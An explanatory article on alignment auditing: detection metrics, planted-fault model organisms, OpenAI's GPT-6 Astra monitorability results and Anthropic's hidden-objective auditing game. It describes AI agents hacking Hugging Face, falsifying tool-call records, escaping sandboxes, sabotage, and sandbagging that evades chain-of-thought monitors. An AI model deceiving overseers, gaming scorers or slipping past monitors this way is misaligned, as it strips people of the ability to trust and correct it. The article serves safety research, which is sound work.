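# Alignment auditing beyond the chain of thought: the techniques and what they have caught

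## What an alignment audit is and how its success is measured

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended behaviour, goals or knowledge. The model is often one that a company is about to release. The auditor may be a person, a team, or an investigator agent, which is an AI agent given a set of tools to examine another model. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report their own objectives, credits the term to Marks and colleagues, who used it in 2025 for a systematic check on whether a model that looks well behaved has hidden aims its developers never wanted. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) use the term more broadly in *AuditBench*, a set of 56 test models for auditors, and also apply it to models that merely flatter everyone they talk to.

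A capability test, by contrast, measures how well a model performs when it tries. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) show in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that such a test can reveal little about intent. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, they trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. They found no significant differences between the models on capability benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But in the audit, an automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts from some 700 starting instructions, and a human researcher who did not know which model was which reviewed the results and classified all five correctly within two hours.

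A live monitor judges the model's actions on real tasks as they come in, and it must use little enough compute to run on a great many of them. An auditor invents the situations, can spend hours on one suspicion, and ends with a finding about the model as a whole. A classifier that helps an auditor can later serve as a monitor, but it would then check so many actions that even a small share of false alarms would be a lot to review.

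### Tokens, activations and the chain of thought

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the list at every position using the lists at that position and earlier ones. These internal numbers are the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) writes h(ℓ, j) for the output of layer ℓ at position j, a vector of d numbers, where d is typically in the thousands. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation.

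The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. This text becomes part of the model's input as it continues, so it can shape the answer, and a reader can learn a good deal from it. But it can leave out considerations that influenced the answer, because the activations of many layers produce only a single token at each step, and nothing requires the model to write every consideration down.

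Researchers look for such omissions by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint towards a different answer, such as a statement that a professor favours it. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 reasoning models this way on 498 questions. Depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of the cases where it had changed the answer. The exact rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on naturally worded prompts with no planted hints.

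Researchers dispute what these tests prove. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Either way, an auditor who reads only the reasoning will miss a hint that changed the answer but isn't mentioned. In September 2026, OpenAI said of its model GPT-6 Astra that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

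### What else an auditor can look at

The available techniques differ in the evidence they use:

- Outputs under systematic prompting: the auditor sends many varied prompts, or makes the model continue an answer that the auditor has begun, and looks for patterns in what comes back.
- Activations, read: the auditor records activations and interprets them, for example with a linear probe (a simple classifier that scores them along one learned direction), a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits them into many features, few of them active at once, which people can try to label) or an activation explainer (a language model trained to describe them in words).
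- Activations, changed: in steering, the auditor adds a direction to the activations, or removes one, and observes how the behaviour shifts.
- An earlier version of the model: the auditor compares weights (the numbers that training sets) or activations before and after a stage of training.
- Trained self-report: the developer trains the model to disclose its own misbehaviour or objectives, and the auditor asks.

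Prompting is a black-box method because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Questioning a model that has already had self-report training is also black-box. White-box methods read or change a model's activations or weights, which requires access that outsiders often lack.

### Why auditors plant faults

Measuring how well a technique works requires knowing which faults there were to find. No one has a full list for naturally occurring misbehaviour, meaning unintended faults that arose in ordinary training. An auditor can check the suspicions a technique raises and learn how many were right, but the faults it missed remain unknown.

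So researchers train or instruct a model to misbehave in a known way, give it to auditors who are not told about the fault, and count correct detections and false accusations. A model given such a fault is usually called a model organism. The sabotaging models at Anthropic were model organisms. Only because Treutlein and colleagues had made them was it possible to report that all three were detected and that neither of two harmless models was falsely accused. These numbers are small, though, and a method that wrongly accuses half of all harmless models would still clear both of these one time in four.

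A larger worry is that planted faults may not resemble natural ones. Researchers usually plant a fault by finetuning, which means training a finished model further on a body of text, often all of it about the fault. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through such models and their originals, averaged the differences in activations over the first five tokens, and decoded the results into words. A model finetuned on false facts about baking cakes yielded "culinary". An investigator agent with this evidence was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the finetuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the specific details. The researchers suspect that a form of overfitting causes this trace, and mixing ordinary text into the finetuning data removed most of it. A fault that grew out of broad, varied training might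 leave no such trace.

That remedy has not held up everywhere. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, one of them a habit of bringing up submarines in any military context, in models of about one billion parameters. They used seven training methods, tuned so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. With one kind of activation explainer, mixing in unrelated data made the quirk substantially harder to find in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and about as easy as before in four. Distillation, in which fresh models were trained on the outputs of the quirky ones, made much more difference. The activation explainer's average success was 16.3% on the distilled models, against 41.1% on the directly trained ones, although the quirks were the same and appeared about as often. These are tiny models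 with trivial faults, but the result suggests that a detection rate measured on model organisms built in one way may not hold for those built in another.

Planting a fault can also make it harder to find, because the training damages the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, describe one organism trained to answer a car-purchase question with only yes or no. When asked to explain its decision, it gave no reasons, which leaves an auditor with less to work with. They also re-examined 19 organisms from the submarine suite with the logit lens, a tool that converts intermediate activations directly into words. The tool recovered more of the quirk from organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76).

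Results were mixed for Wang and colleagues' own model organisms, which are medical models with planted biases about a patient's race, gender or age. White-box tools picked up more signs of the bias in race-bias models with higher medical accuracy, but fewer in gender-bias models with better chat quality. These results are correlational, as Wang and colleagues point out, and they don't provide a simple way to convert a detection rate for planted behaviors into one for behaviors that arise naturally.

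The Anthropic saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, which made the auditor's task easier. The two harmless models in that game made it harder, because they were more erratic than the released Claude models and this noise masked two of the three saboteurs in the average scores. If the saboteurs had been compared with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the scores alone would have exposed all three.

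### Detection rate, false positive rate, precision and AUROC

Suppose a detector looks at a set of cases and flags some of them, and the truth about each case is known. Write TP for the bad cases it flags (true positives), FN for the bad cases it misses, FP for the harmless cases it flags, and TN for the harmless cases it passes. Then:

- detection rate = TP / (TP + FN), the share of bad cases that the detector flags, also known as the true positive rate or recall
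- false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of harmless cases that it flags
- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of its flags that are right

Many detectors give each case a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which cases are flagged. A lower threshold catches more bad cases but raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half.

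AUROC = P(score of bad case > score of harmless case) + ½ P(the scores are equal)

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and a detector that guesses has 0.5.

Of these figures, only precision depends on how common bad cases are, and people often misread the figures as a result. In an invented example, an AI agent carries out 100,000 tasks and misbehaves in 60 of them. A detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%.

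| | Bad tasks | Harmless tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 57 | 999 | 1,056 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 98,941 | 98,944 |
| Total | 60 | 99,940 | 100,000 |

The detector catches 57 of the 60 bad tasks and raises about 999 false alarms. Its precision is 57 / 1,056, so about 5% of its flags are right, and a reviewer has to read between eighteen and nineteen flagged tasks for each real one. In general, if π is the share of cases that are bad (the base rate), D the detection rate and F the false positive rate:

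precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

The same detector would have a precision of 99% on a test set that is half bad and half harmless. Its AUROC would be high and the same in both settings. Straight lines from the bottom-left and top-right corners of the ROC plot to the detector's one known point already give an area of 0.97 under them. The false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.06% for even half of the flags to be correct at the base rate of 60 in 100,000.

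The detector is still useful despite its low precision, because a reviewer has to read only 1,056 tasks instead of 100,000. A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If it also had a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, and its mistakes were independent of the detector's, about 54 real cases and 10 false alarms would remain. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since a harmless task that looks suspicious to one checker may well look suspicious to the other.

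### Flagging a response and naming a behaviour

A detector classifies a response as bad or not, while an auditor describes the hidden behaviour, for example "this model favours one country's interests when it discusses policy". Either can succeed without the other. A linear probe may reliably pick out deceptive answers without revealing the model's objective. *Spilling the Beans* stresses this limit, distinguishing classification from discovering the content of an objective. An auditor may also name a behaviour correctly after seeing three instances of it but have no way to detect others.

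The scoring also differs. Sheshadri and colleagues let their investigator agent submit ten guesses about each model, and count a success if a language model judges that at least one describes the planted behaviour. Wang and colleagues have a judge grade the auditor's description from 1 to 5. Neither score is a detection rate as defined by the formulas above. Wrong guesses among the ten are not penalised, and if every model in the set has a planted fault, there are no clean models on which to measure false accusations. A guess that correctly describes a flaw the model had before the fault was planted still counts as a miss.

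An auditor can flag individual transcripts correctly and still misjudge the model as a whole. In the Anthropic game, the automated agent almost always identified the sabotage correctly in its notes on individual transcripts, but it failed to flag two of the three saboteurs in its overall summaries. It missed them because the evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts, many with milder oddities. The human researcher found those two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts one at a time.

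## GPT-6 Astra: why its developer wants audits that do not rely on written reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In most of OpenAI's tests, Astra broke rules less often than the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but its written reasoning revealed less about what it was doing. OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published the same day, that the monitoring results underscored the need for "alignment auditing techniques beyond examining the model's chain of thought".

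### Three monitors and one score

CoT monitorability is how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. To measure it, OpenAI had Astra carry out tasks and asked a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a question about what Astra had done. It then checked the answer against labels from a grader. The monitor came in three versions:

- The CoT-only monitor sees the inputs and the chain of thought.
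- The action-only monitor sees the inputs, the outputs, and the tool calls with their results.
- The full-context monitor sees all of this. OpenAI uses the same approach to watch Astra in real use.

The tests come mostly from a suite that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In some, researchers change the model's environment, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor must tell whether the change influenced the answer. In others, the problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor must work out which steps the model took. A third group asks the monitor to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the model was reward hacking (getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend).

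OpenAI summarises each monitor's performance as g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), a paper on how monitorability changes during training, gives the formula:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the detection rate. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of harmless cases that the monitor does not flag, or one minus the false positive rate. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. Like AUROC, g-mean² does not depend on how common bad cases are. Some of the scores rest on very little data, since OpenAI accepts a result in the third group of tests with as few as three positive cases.

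### Less in the reasoning, more in the actions

Averaged over the tests, the CoT-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, and the full-context monitor did worse at most output lengths. The action-only monitor did better on Astra than on Sol, but monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that saw only actions.

Most of the fall comes from Astra writing less. Its reasoning often leaves out or weakens the evidence that a monitor needs, and is empty or nearly empty more often than Sol's. When both models used medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower than Sol in almost every test. The gap largely closed in three tests when OpenAI compared longer stretches of reasoning of equal length. One of the three was a set of coding tasks that the model cannot complete within the rules.

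The gap remained even with longer reasoning in a test of destructive actions and in a set of health questions that include a patient's opinion. In these tests, material that researchers had added shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified each answer as if Astra had reached it independently. Experiments with planted hints look for the same kind of omission. Astra's wording can also mislead a monitor. In the impossible coding tasks, it tended to describe a workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol more openly called it a way past the constraint. OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment.

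The rise in action-only scores only partly reflects real improvement. In two tests, Astra did improve, acknowledging the added material more often in its final answers. In another, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less well. Two further gains came from the monitor's mistakes about Sol.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that Astra has a 50% chance of solving a competition maths problem that takes a person 30.9 minutes when it uses no chain of thought. For Sol, the figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. OpenAI found a similar increase in its own tests. It does not plan to offer a setting that turns reasoning off, but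 whenever Astra skips written reasoning unprompted, the monitor has only its actions to judge. Those are enough to expose a highly destructive act, but may not be enough to tell deliberately poor work from an honest mistake.

### Control over the reasoning, and instructed sandbagging

CoT controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning. OpenAI tests it by giving the model a benchmark problem along with an instruction, such as to use only lowercase letters in its reasoning or to avoid certain relevant words. A low score is better, because a model that cannot follow such instructions probably cannot disguise its reasoning either. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. In UK AISI's own test, Astra scored 93% and Sol 48%. Both tests found that control weakens as the reasoning gets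 longer.

Astra's ability to control its chain of thought rose during reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that produces reasoning models. Earlier results had pointed the other way. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters, and in the study behind that test, reinforcement learning cut controllability by more than a factor of ten. OpenAI is still looking for the cause of Astra's increase. It is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning to any significant degree, and it found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without a chain of thought.

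OpenAI then tested whether Astra could use this control to hide sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. It gave Astra and Sol 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, three times each, and told them to do badly. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. For the questions that a model normally got right but got wrong under this instruction, OpenAI measured how often a CoT-only monitor built to spot sandbagging detected it. When OpenAI also told the models to evade detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of Astra's cases and nearly 100% of Sol's.

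On 50 software tasks under the same instructions, the monitor caught none of Astra's sandbagging. Sol can't be compared because it did not sandbag on these tasks even when told to. OpenAI also tried the first layer of its production monitoring, which reads the whole transcript. On the multiple-choice questions, this layer caught almost nothing from either model, whether or not OpenAI had told the model to evade detection. On the software tasks, it caught less than half of Astra's sandbagging without that instruction and 2.1% with it. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

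These experiments show what Astra can do when instructed, but little about whether it would sandbag unprompted. In an experiment that came closer to that question, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server but did not tell it to hide the attack. The CoT-only monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added only a note that such a monitor was watching, Astra wrote much less and the detection rate fell substantially. A similar note had made no difference to the multiple-choice sandbagging.

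Monitors that could see the actions did far better against sabotage than against sandbagging. The full-context monitor caught every successful attack on the decoy server and every attempt to escape a restricted environment. In a test where Astra sabotaged a copy of OpenAI's own services, a sensitive full-context monitor caught nearly all of the sabotage. OpenAI's production system did less well because Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert that summons the security team. Sandbagging gives these monitors no incriminating action to detect, since a deliberately wrong answer looks just like an honest mistake.

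OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides real work in reasoning that appears to be about something else. It asked the model to secretly solve maths problems while writing software, using problems that normally take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens of output. Astra could solve some of them, but a full-context monitor looking for irrelevant maths always detected the hidden work. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. That limit is useful today, but UK AISI's maths results suggest that the range of tasks that need no chain of thought is growing quickly.

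### OpenAI's case that Astra is better aligned

OpenAI argues that monitoring is a second line of defence and that Astra's better conduct justified releasing it. Its comparisons with Sol, run without the usual safeguards, include the following:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
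| Attacked an off-limits decoy during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Drew a flag for severe misbehaviour in 54,218 replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra's training had finished, so it cannot have trained Astra on them. The replayed coding tasks are the closest to ordinary work, but OpenAI judged misbehaviour in them by reading the model's chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, some of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could be because OpenAI detected less of the misbehaviour.

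Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes all these results harder to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, against 36 of 100 for Sol. But at maximum reasoning effort, Astra wrote in 50.6% of samples that it was being evaluated, and it may have recognised the test in others without writing so. Apollo concluded that with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

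Removing the samples in which a model mentions a test is therefore only a partial remedy. OpenAI removed them from the replayed coding tasks, where Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases and Sol's in 2.8%. Astra still drew about 57% fewer severe flags, but any cases of unwritten awareness would have stayed in the comparison.

UK AISI got a contrasting result from simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be on by accident. It tested whether the models would attack outside software projects. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%. The behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the rules. In figures OpenAI published, Astra acted this way in 60 of 499 samples when the rules did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.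 Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and UK AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions.

On 9 September OpenAI expanded the limitations listed in the system card. The card now states that a test without failures does not show that the model will behave reliably in other settings, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the model's evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

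### The dispute over recurrent depth

Some critics have a deeper concern about Astra's design. In the week of the release, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, also called looped Transformers, in part of the model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, explains that an ordinary model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped model sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. Each pass can do some of the reasoning, and none of the intermediate results appear as text.

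Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the AI industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". Several critics Kahn quotes worry more about the precedent than about Astra. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that other companies might take the method further even if OpenAI does not, and he urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

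OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He and other OpenAI researchers criticised the report as alarmist and said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder, but for reasons unrelated to architecture. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports OpenAI's position that Astra's thinking has not moved into a hidden layer and that the company did not set out to make it write less.

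OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the rise in controllability. That does not settle the critics' main point, which is about how much a model can work out before it writes anything. Astra also became much better at solving problems without a chain of thought. Extra internal passes would be expected to cause this improvement, but more training or a larger model could also cause it. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart until OpenAI publishes the details of the architecture, which Pachocki has promised to do.

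### What investigators had after the Hugging Face intrusion

In the weeks before Astra's release, investigators had to reconstruct a serious incident largely from written records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) states that Astra was not involved. After the break-in, OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

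METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, and on a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged on an unsanctioned message board. The team also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. It could ask for more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

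About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that METR could not query, so METR could not put it back in a similar situation or record its activations. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not query the model either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The transcripts were also not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. The cases METR found were all small and obvious trials, but its automated search missed some cases, and METR could not rule out subtler ones. METR also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and about 5% of the agents in the incident had run on the same model. METR caught its analysis agents making errors and could not rule out that they had misled it.

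The agents showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read them too. They discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning, including their plans to tamper with the record. That reasoning suggested to METR that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and it helped expose the falsified commands. Investigators could depend on such evidence much less with a model that controls its reasoning as well as Astra does.

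Shortly before this investigation began, METR listed what a thorough one would require. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the list includes running every model involved and reproducing its behaviour, seeing complete transcripts, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar incidents.

### The alternatives OpenAI has named

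OpenAI called for new auditing techniques, but the alternatives in its system card are ways of monitoring. It says monitorability could come from activation monitoring, from confessions (reports that a model learns to give about its own misbehaviour), or from a combination of methods. It is also studying ways to train models so that their reasoning is easier to monitor, without teaching them to obscure it, and looking for defences against misbehaviour that involves no chain of thought. OpenAI says it will not accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. It admits that it is unsure whether these efforts will work.

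Before Astra, OpenAI was already using activations to detect cyber abuse. According to its account of the preparations for Astra, it added classifiers with GPT-5.6 that read the model's activations to detect people misusing it to attack computer systems. Classifiers that can detect a request for an exploit may not detect that a model is deceiving its developer.

OpenAI has since described a system that looks for misbehaviour by the model. Its first layer is a set of probes on the model's activations, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigator agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a human needs to step in. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, and internal use of its coding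 agent, Codex.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July intrusion through this system. In the replay, it alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their restricted environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, the system also flagged a new incident within 15 minutes, when a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. These are only two events, and OpenAI already knew about the first when it ran the replay, so they don't establish a detection rate or a false positive rate. The system also still reads the chain of thought, so it is unclear how much the probes would catch without it.

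## A hidden objective in a trained model: human teams, then automated investigators

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an audit beyond the chain of thought at Anthropic eighteen months before OpenAI called for such audits. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, they describe training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams of researchers, who did not know the objective, to find it. The model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which predates Anthropic's reasoning models, so the teams had no chain of thought to read. Between them, the teams worked from the model's answers, activations and training data.

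### Planting the objective

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, called the reward model, learns to imitate human ratings, and the chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model makes systematic errors, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. The planted objective was to do whatever reward models rate highly, even when the rating is clearly mistaken.

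The researchers started by inventing 52 such errors, or biases. According to one, reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even for an omelette. According to another, they mark down answers that tell a user with a health problem to see a doctor. The training then had three parts:

1. Documents: the researchers generated a large number of texts that looked like blog posts, academic papers or webinar transcripts, and trained the model on them. These described the 52 biases as real and credited their discovery to a fictional Oxford study. This taught the model about the biases but did not make it exploit them.
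2. Rewards: through finetuning and reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases.
3. Concealment: the model readily admitted that it wanted a high score, so alongside the second part the researchers trained it never to give this reason. One method was to teach it that reward models penalise such admissions, which made hiding the objective a way of pursuing it.

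The five remaining biases tested whether the model had learned an objective or only 47 separate habits. The model exploited those five as well, although their only connection to the other 47 was the claim that reward models score them highly.

A further test used biases that were absent from the model's training. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, which reports rebuilding the model on Meta's openly available Llama 3.3 70B. The model reads several news articles, one of which attributes a preference, such as a liking for bullet points, to a reward model or, for comparison, to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. During training, the gap between how often the Haiku model followed a reward model's preference and how often it followed someone else's grew by 11 percentage points. The Llama copy showed only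 a small increase, with largely overlapping confidence intervals. The Haiku model had therefore learned something more general than a list of biases, though the effect on new biases was modest.

### The blind game

The group that trained the model kept its methods secret from the auditors. It gave them the model and a representative sample of the training data, with different levels of access for different teams. After a period of open investigation, it told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked the team to find the root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. To win, a team had to trace the behaviour to errors in reward models and identify the 52 biases.

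Auditors found many oddities through ordinary conversation but no explanation for them. When asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model said vaguely that the chocolate added depth of flavour. It also rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. Some auditors used prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. They made the opening look like a private note about what not to mention, and the model sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

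Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. According to Anthropic, all three broke through by finding the very small part of the training data that discussed reward-model biases. They could then read those documents to get the full list of biases, or ask the model for everything it knew about them. The concealment training had evidently not stopped the model from answering that question. In the fastest team, a single researcher found the documents in 90 minutes.

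The fourth team had no access to the training data and did not find the cause. Anthropic concludes that access to the data was crucial, which fits how the other teams won. But the game can't show how much access to the model's weights or activations mattered. The teams' access to the model also varied, and four teams are too few to separate the effects of access, skill and luck.

An outside auditor would often be in the fourth team's position, because developers seldom share their training data. Even a developer with all its data may not repeat the successful teams' result. Anthropic warns that there may be no small set of documents that fully explains a real fault.

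### Searching features and searching documents

The fastest team found the documents with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits activations into features. The search had four steps:

1. The researcher gave the model a prompt such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors".
2. The SAE showed which features were active while the model processed it.
3. For each of these features, the researcher looked up the training passages on which it was most active.
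4. For one feature, these passages were about reward-model biases, and they led the researcher to the planted documents.

Anthropic was astonished at first because the method seemed to extract hidden knowledge from the model. Anthropic then noticed a simpler explanation: the prompt and the documents were both about unintended behaviour in AI systems. It tested this explanation with semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. Given the same sentence as the query, semantic search found the documents equally well. Auditors who could search the training data therefore did not need the SAE for this step.

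The SAE had an advantage when the auditor started from an odd behaviour and had no guess about its cause. If the query is a recipe for a chocolate omelette, semantic search returns more recipes. But the SAE features active while the model writes that recipe include some for reward-model biases as well as some for cooking. Anthropic switched the bias features on and off and showed that they caused the model to add chocolate. Semantic search cannot provide such evidence because it only compares texts.

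Anthropic ran this comparison after the game, when it already knew the answer. An auditor without that knowledge would have to recognise the important feature among many irrelevant ones. The SAE also had an unusual advantage because its training data included the planted documents. Anthropic says the work does not establish whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice. It has since tried activation explainers on an audit of this kind.

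In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a public SAE made for the original Llama model, which had never processed the planted documents. They looked at the 20 features most active at the start of the assistant's turn. One was active both on the planted documents and where the model exploited a bias, for instance by recommending a film or quoting a country's population in brackets.

In the original model, however, that feature had responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, along with some material about machine learning. An auditor who relied on the usual label could easily have overlooked it. The researchers ran no blind game, so they don't know whether the feature would have helped anyone find the objective.

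### Having the model write the user's turn

A chat model receives a conversation as one continuous text, with markers showing who is speaking. It normally writes only the assistant's part, but an auditor can have it continue the conversation by writing the user's messages too. The model's concealment training covered only what it said as the assistant. When writing as the user, it sometimes asked about "the Oxford study on AI biases", which exists only in the planted documents. An auditor can use a question like that to decide what to look for in the training data.

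But the simulated user revealed information about the biases in only 1.2% of samples. A variant in which the model continued a third-person description of the assistant did so in 11.4%. For example, an auditor might begin a sentence about why the assistant added chocolate to the recipes and let the model finish it. Marks, the study's lead author, later described the simulated user as "only marginally effective".

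Even with no prompt, the model revealed such information in 2.4% of the texts it generated. Marks attributed this to how the researchers had trained it, and expected a rate near zero if they had mixed the documents into its original training. He also thought it plausibly important for all the techniques that the training data openly discussed models with this objective. If a model learned a motive purely from rewards, auditors would have no training documents describing it to find, and the model might be less able to put it into words.

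One of the Anthropic saboteurs did reveal its motive without any such documents. When Treutlein and colleagues gave it the words "The next time I'm deployed," it continued with a plan to insert "vulnerabilities and backdoors". The auditor in that game had not found this example. The researchers suspect that the saboteur revealed its motive because they had trained it to imitate answers from a model instructed to commit sabotage, so the result may not carry over to a motive that arose naturally.

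Sheshadri and colleagues had Claude invent conversations designed to extract a confession from the Llama copy, then trained the copy to resist them. Before this training, both methods that have the model write as someone other than the assistant had worked. Afterwards, their success rates fell to nearly zero, with 100 samples each. For the simulated user, this is weak evidence of a difference from the original study, because a method that works 1.2% of the time would fail 100 times in a row in about 30% of such tests. For third-person text, the difference from the original 11.4% is too large to be chance.

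### Three auditing agents

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An AI agent can start afresh any number of times, which makes it possible to measure a success rate and to see how it changes with different tools. In July 2025, Anthropic presented three such agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*:

| Agent | Task | Result on planted behaviour |
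|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find the hidden objective from the human game | 13% of single runs, 42% with pooled runs |
| Evaluation agent | Build a test for a behaviour described to it | Test told models with and without the behaviour apart in 88% of runs |
| Red-teaming agent | Look for any worrying behaviour in many conversations | Found 7 of 10 behaviours |

The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It often settled on an early hypothesis and stopped considering others, so Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another agent combine their findings. This raised the success rate from 13% to 42%.

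Boyer (2025), in reading-group notes on the report, adds that each run took three to eight hours and that the combining agent started with ten reports. If each report independently had a 13% chance of being right, about 75% of sets of ten would contain at least one correct report. The combining agent succeeded much less often than that, so it seems to have struggled to recognise a correct explanation even when one was available.

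Anthropic found that both the interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning. Boyer interprets the results to mean that the investigator needed at least one of the two. If so, removing the interpretability tools would hurt its performance most when it also could not search the data. This matches the human game, where either tool could lead to the same documents.

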